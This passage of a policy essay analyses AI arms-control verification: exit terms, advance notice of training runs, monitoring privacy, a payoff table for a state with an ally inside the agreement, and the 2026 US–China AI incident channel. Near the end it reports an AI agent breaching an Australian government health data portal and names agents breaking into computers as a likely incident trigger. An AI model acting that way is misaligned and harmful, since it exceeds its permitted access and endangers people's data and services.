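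Four months' notice would also give a departing council member less time to collect findings than the draft's 12 months. But an easier exit makes it more tempting to join, learn what the others are doing and leave, and none of Finke's criteria covers that. A fixed end date also leaves members with little to lose if they stop cooperating in the last few months.

### Warning without limits

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published in the defence journal *War on the Rocks*, examines a more modest bargain. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed size, and a joint secretariat would check records of chip use. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, and each would gain some assurance that the other was not about to surprise it.

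Daley points out that a clear leader might refuse to take part. If a large lead could become permanent, advance warning would help the state that was behind to respond. In the model, b would be low for the leader and d would be high. A leader that refused would not necessarily be free-riding, since its rival could also keep its plans secret. The bargain is most plausible when both governments think neither is far ahead, or doubt that a lead would last.

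Daley warns that even a series of narrow reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the other side combined them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A state would also have to consider what future AI systems might infer from stored records. Some of the data that a state kept after leaving the agreement could therefore become more valuable with age, unlike in the example above.

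One proposal is that monitoring should have "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, instead of trusting them to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

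But better privacy may not settle the argument. When states restrict access to protect secrets, more doubt remains about compliance, and opponents of an agreement can use that doubt to demand deeper inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

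### A state that refuses inspection but has an ally inside

Suppose that ten states accept inspection, each losing 3 units of benefit by doing so, and that the full findings about any one of them are worth 1 unit to a reader. Another state refuses inspection, but an ally among the ten passes on four-fifths of what it reads, as Belarus could have done for Russia. Each of the other nine would lose 8 units if the refusing state saw the full findings about it. A member that left would receive nothing.

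If all members receive full findings, each of the nine gets 9 − 3 − 6.4 = −0.4 and would rather leave. The refuser gets 8 from its ally. By joining, it could read about all ten directly, but after paying for inspection it would have only 7. The agreement could try to fix this in three ways:

- With tiered access, a few states read everything and the rest, including the ally, get summaries. Assume the summaries contain half the value and half the harm.
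- With delayed release, everyone gets full findings later. Assume the delay halves their value but reduces the harm by only a quarter, because a warning goes stale faster than a secret.
- With verdicts only, the inspectors report that a state is compliant or non-compliant. Assume this keeps 70% of the value and reduces the harm to 0.5, even though the refuser learns every verdict.

| What members receive | Value to an ordinary member | Value to the refuser outside | Value to the refuser if it joins |
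|---|---|---|---|
| Full findings | −0.4 | 8 | 7 |
| Summaries | −1.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Delayed findings | −3.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Verdicts only | 2.8 | 7 | 4 |

Tiered access halves both the leak and the benefit members get for accepting inspection. It fails badly if the refuser's ally is on the upper tier. An ordinary member would then read only summaries, while the refuser would read most of the full findings about that member, for a net value of −4.9. The draft agreement has this weakness because its upper tier consists of the United States and China, and each has friends it might want to help.

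Delaying inspection reports suits this kind of agreement less than it suits the others, because members want to know about a forbidden training run before it finishes. A report that arrives months later may be too late to act on.

Verdicts are the only one of these remedies that makes inspection worthwhile for ordinary members, but they do not persuade the refuser to join. Because the verdicts leak completely, the refuser gets the same 7 whether or not it is inspected. Members would have to offer it something else, such as the right to buy chips, worth more than 3, the cost of being inspected.

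Verdicts come out ahead in the numbers partly because the calculation is based on members believing them. The dispute over Lop Nur showed the value of letting many governments examine the same recordings. A finding of non-compliance without evidence would be a poor basis for sanctions, let alone an air strike, and the accused state would call it a fabrication. A sensible compromise would be to issue verdicts routinely and release the supporting evidence to more members only after an accusation. Only accused states would then risk having to reveal secrets to clear their names.

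The United States and China would probably still demand the full findings about each other, but the draft could give each council member only verdicts on third countries unless there was a specific suspicion. The two countries would then have less information to pass on.

### The US–China incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's government confirmed both the next day, but called the technology AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The next round of talks is due by November in the American statement and in November in the Chinese one.

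The announcements provide for an exchange of views and for messages about incidents, but not for inspections, declarations of computing sites or advance notice of training runs. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that neither the incidents that would justify using it nor the information each side would supply had been specified. As of December 2026, public reports do not make clear whether the November talks settled any of this.

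Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their leading companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

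A government could free-ride on the channel by receiving reports and never sending any. Because the channel has only two participants, the other government would probably notice if an incident crossed the border, but it might never hear of a dangerous failure inside a company's own network. A government could also avoid having anything to report by not asking its companies about incidents. California's incident reports, for example, go to a state office, so they would reach Beijing only if somebody first passed them to Washington.

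The arrangement does not include other countries, even when an incident affects them. VOA reported that, according to Australian authorities, an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in Australia. If a similar agent were active in China, Washington might warn Beijing through the new channel, but the announcements do not entitle Australia to the same warning.
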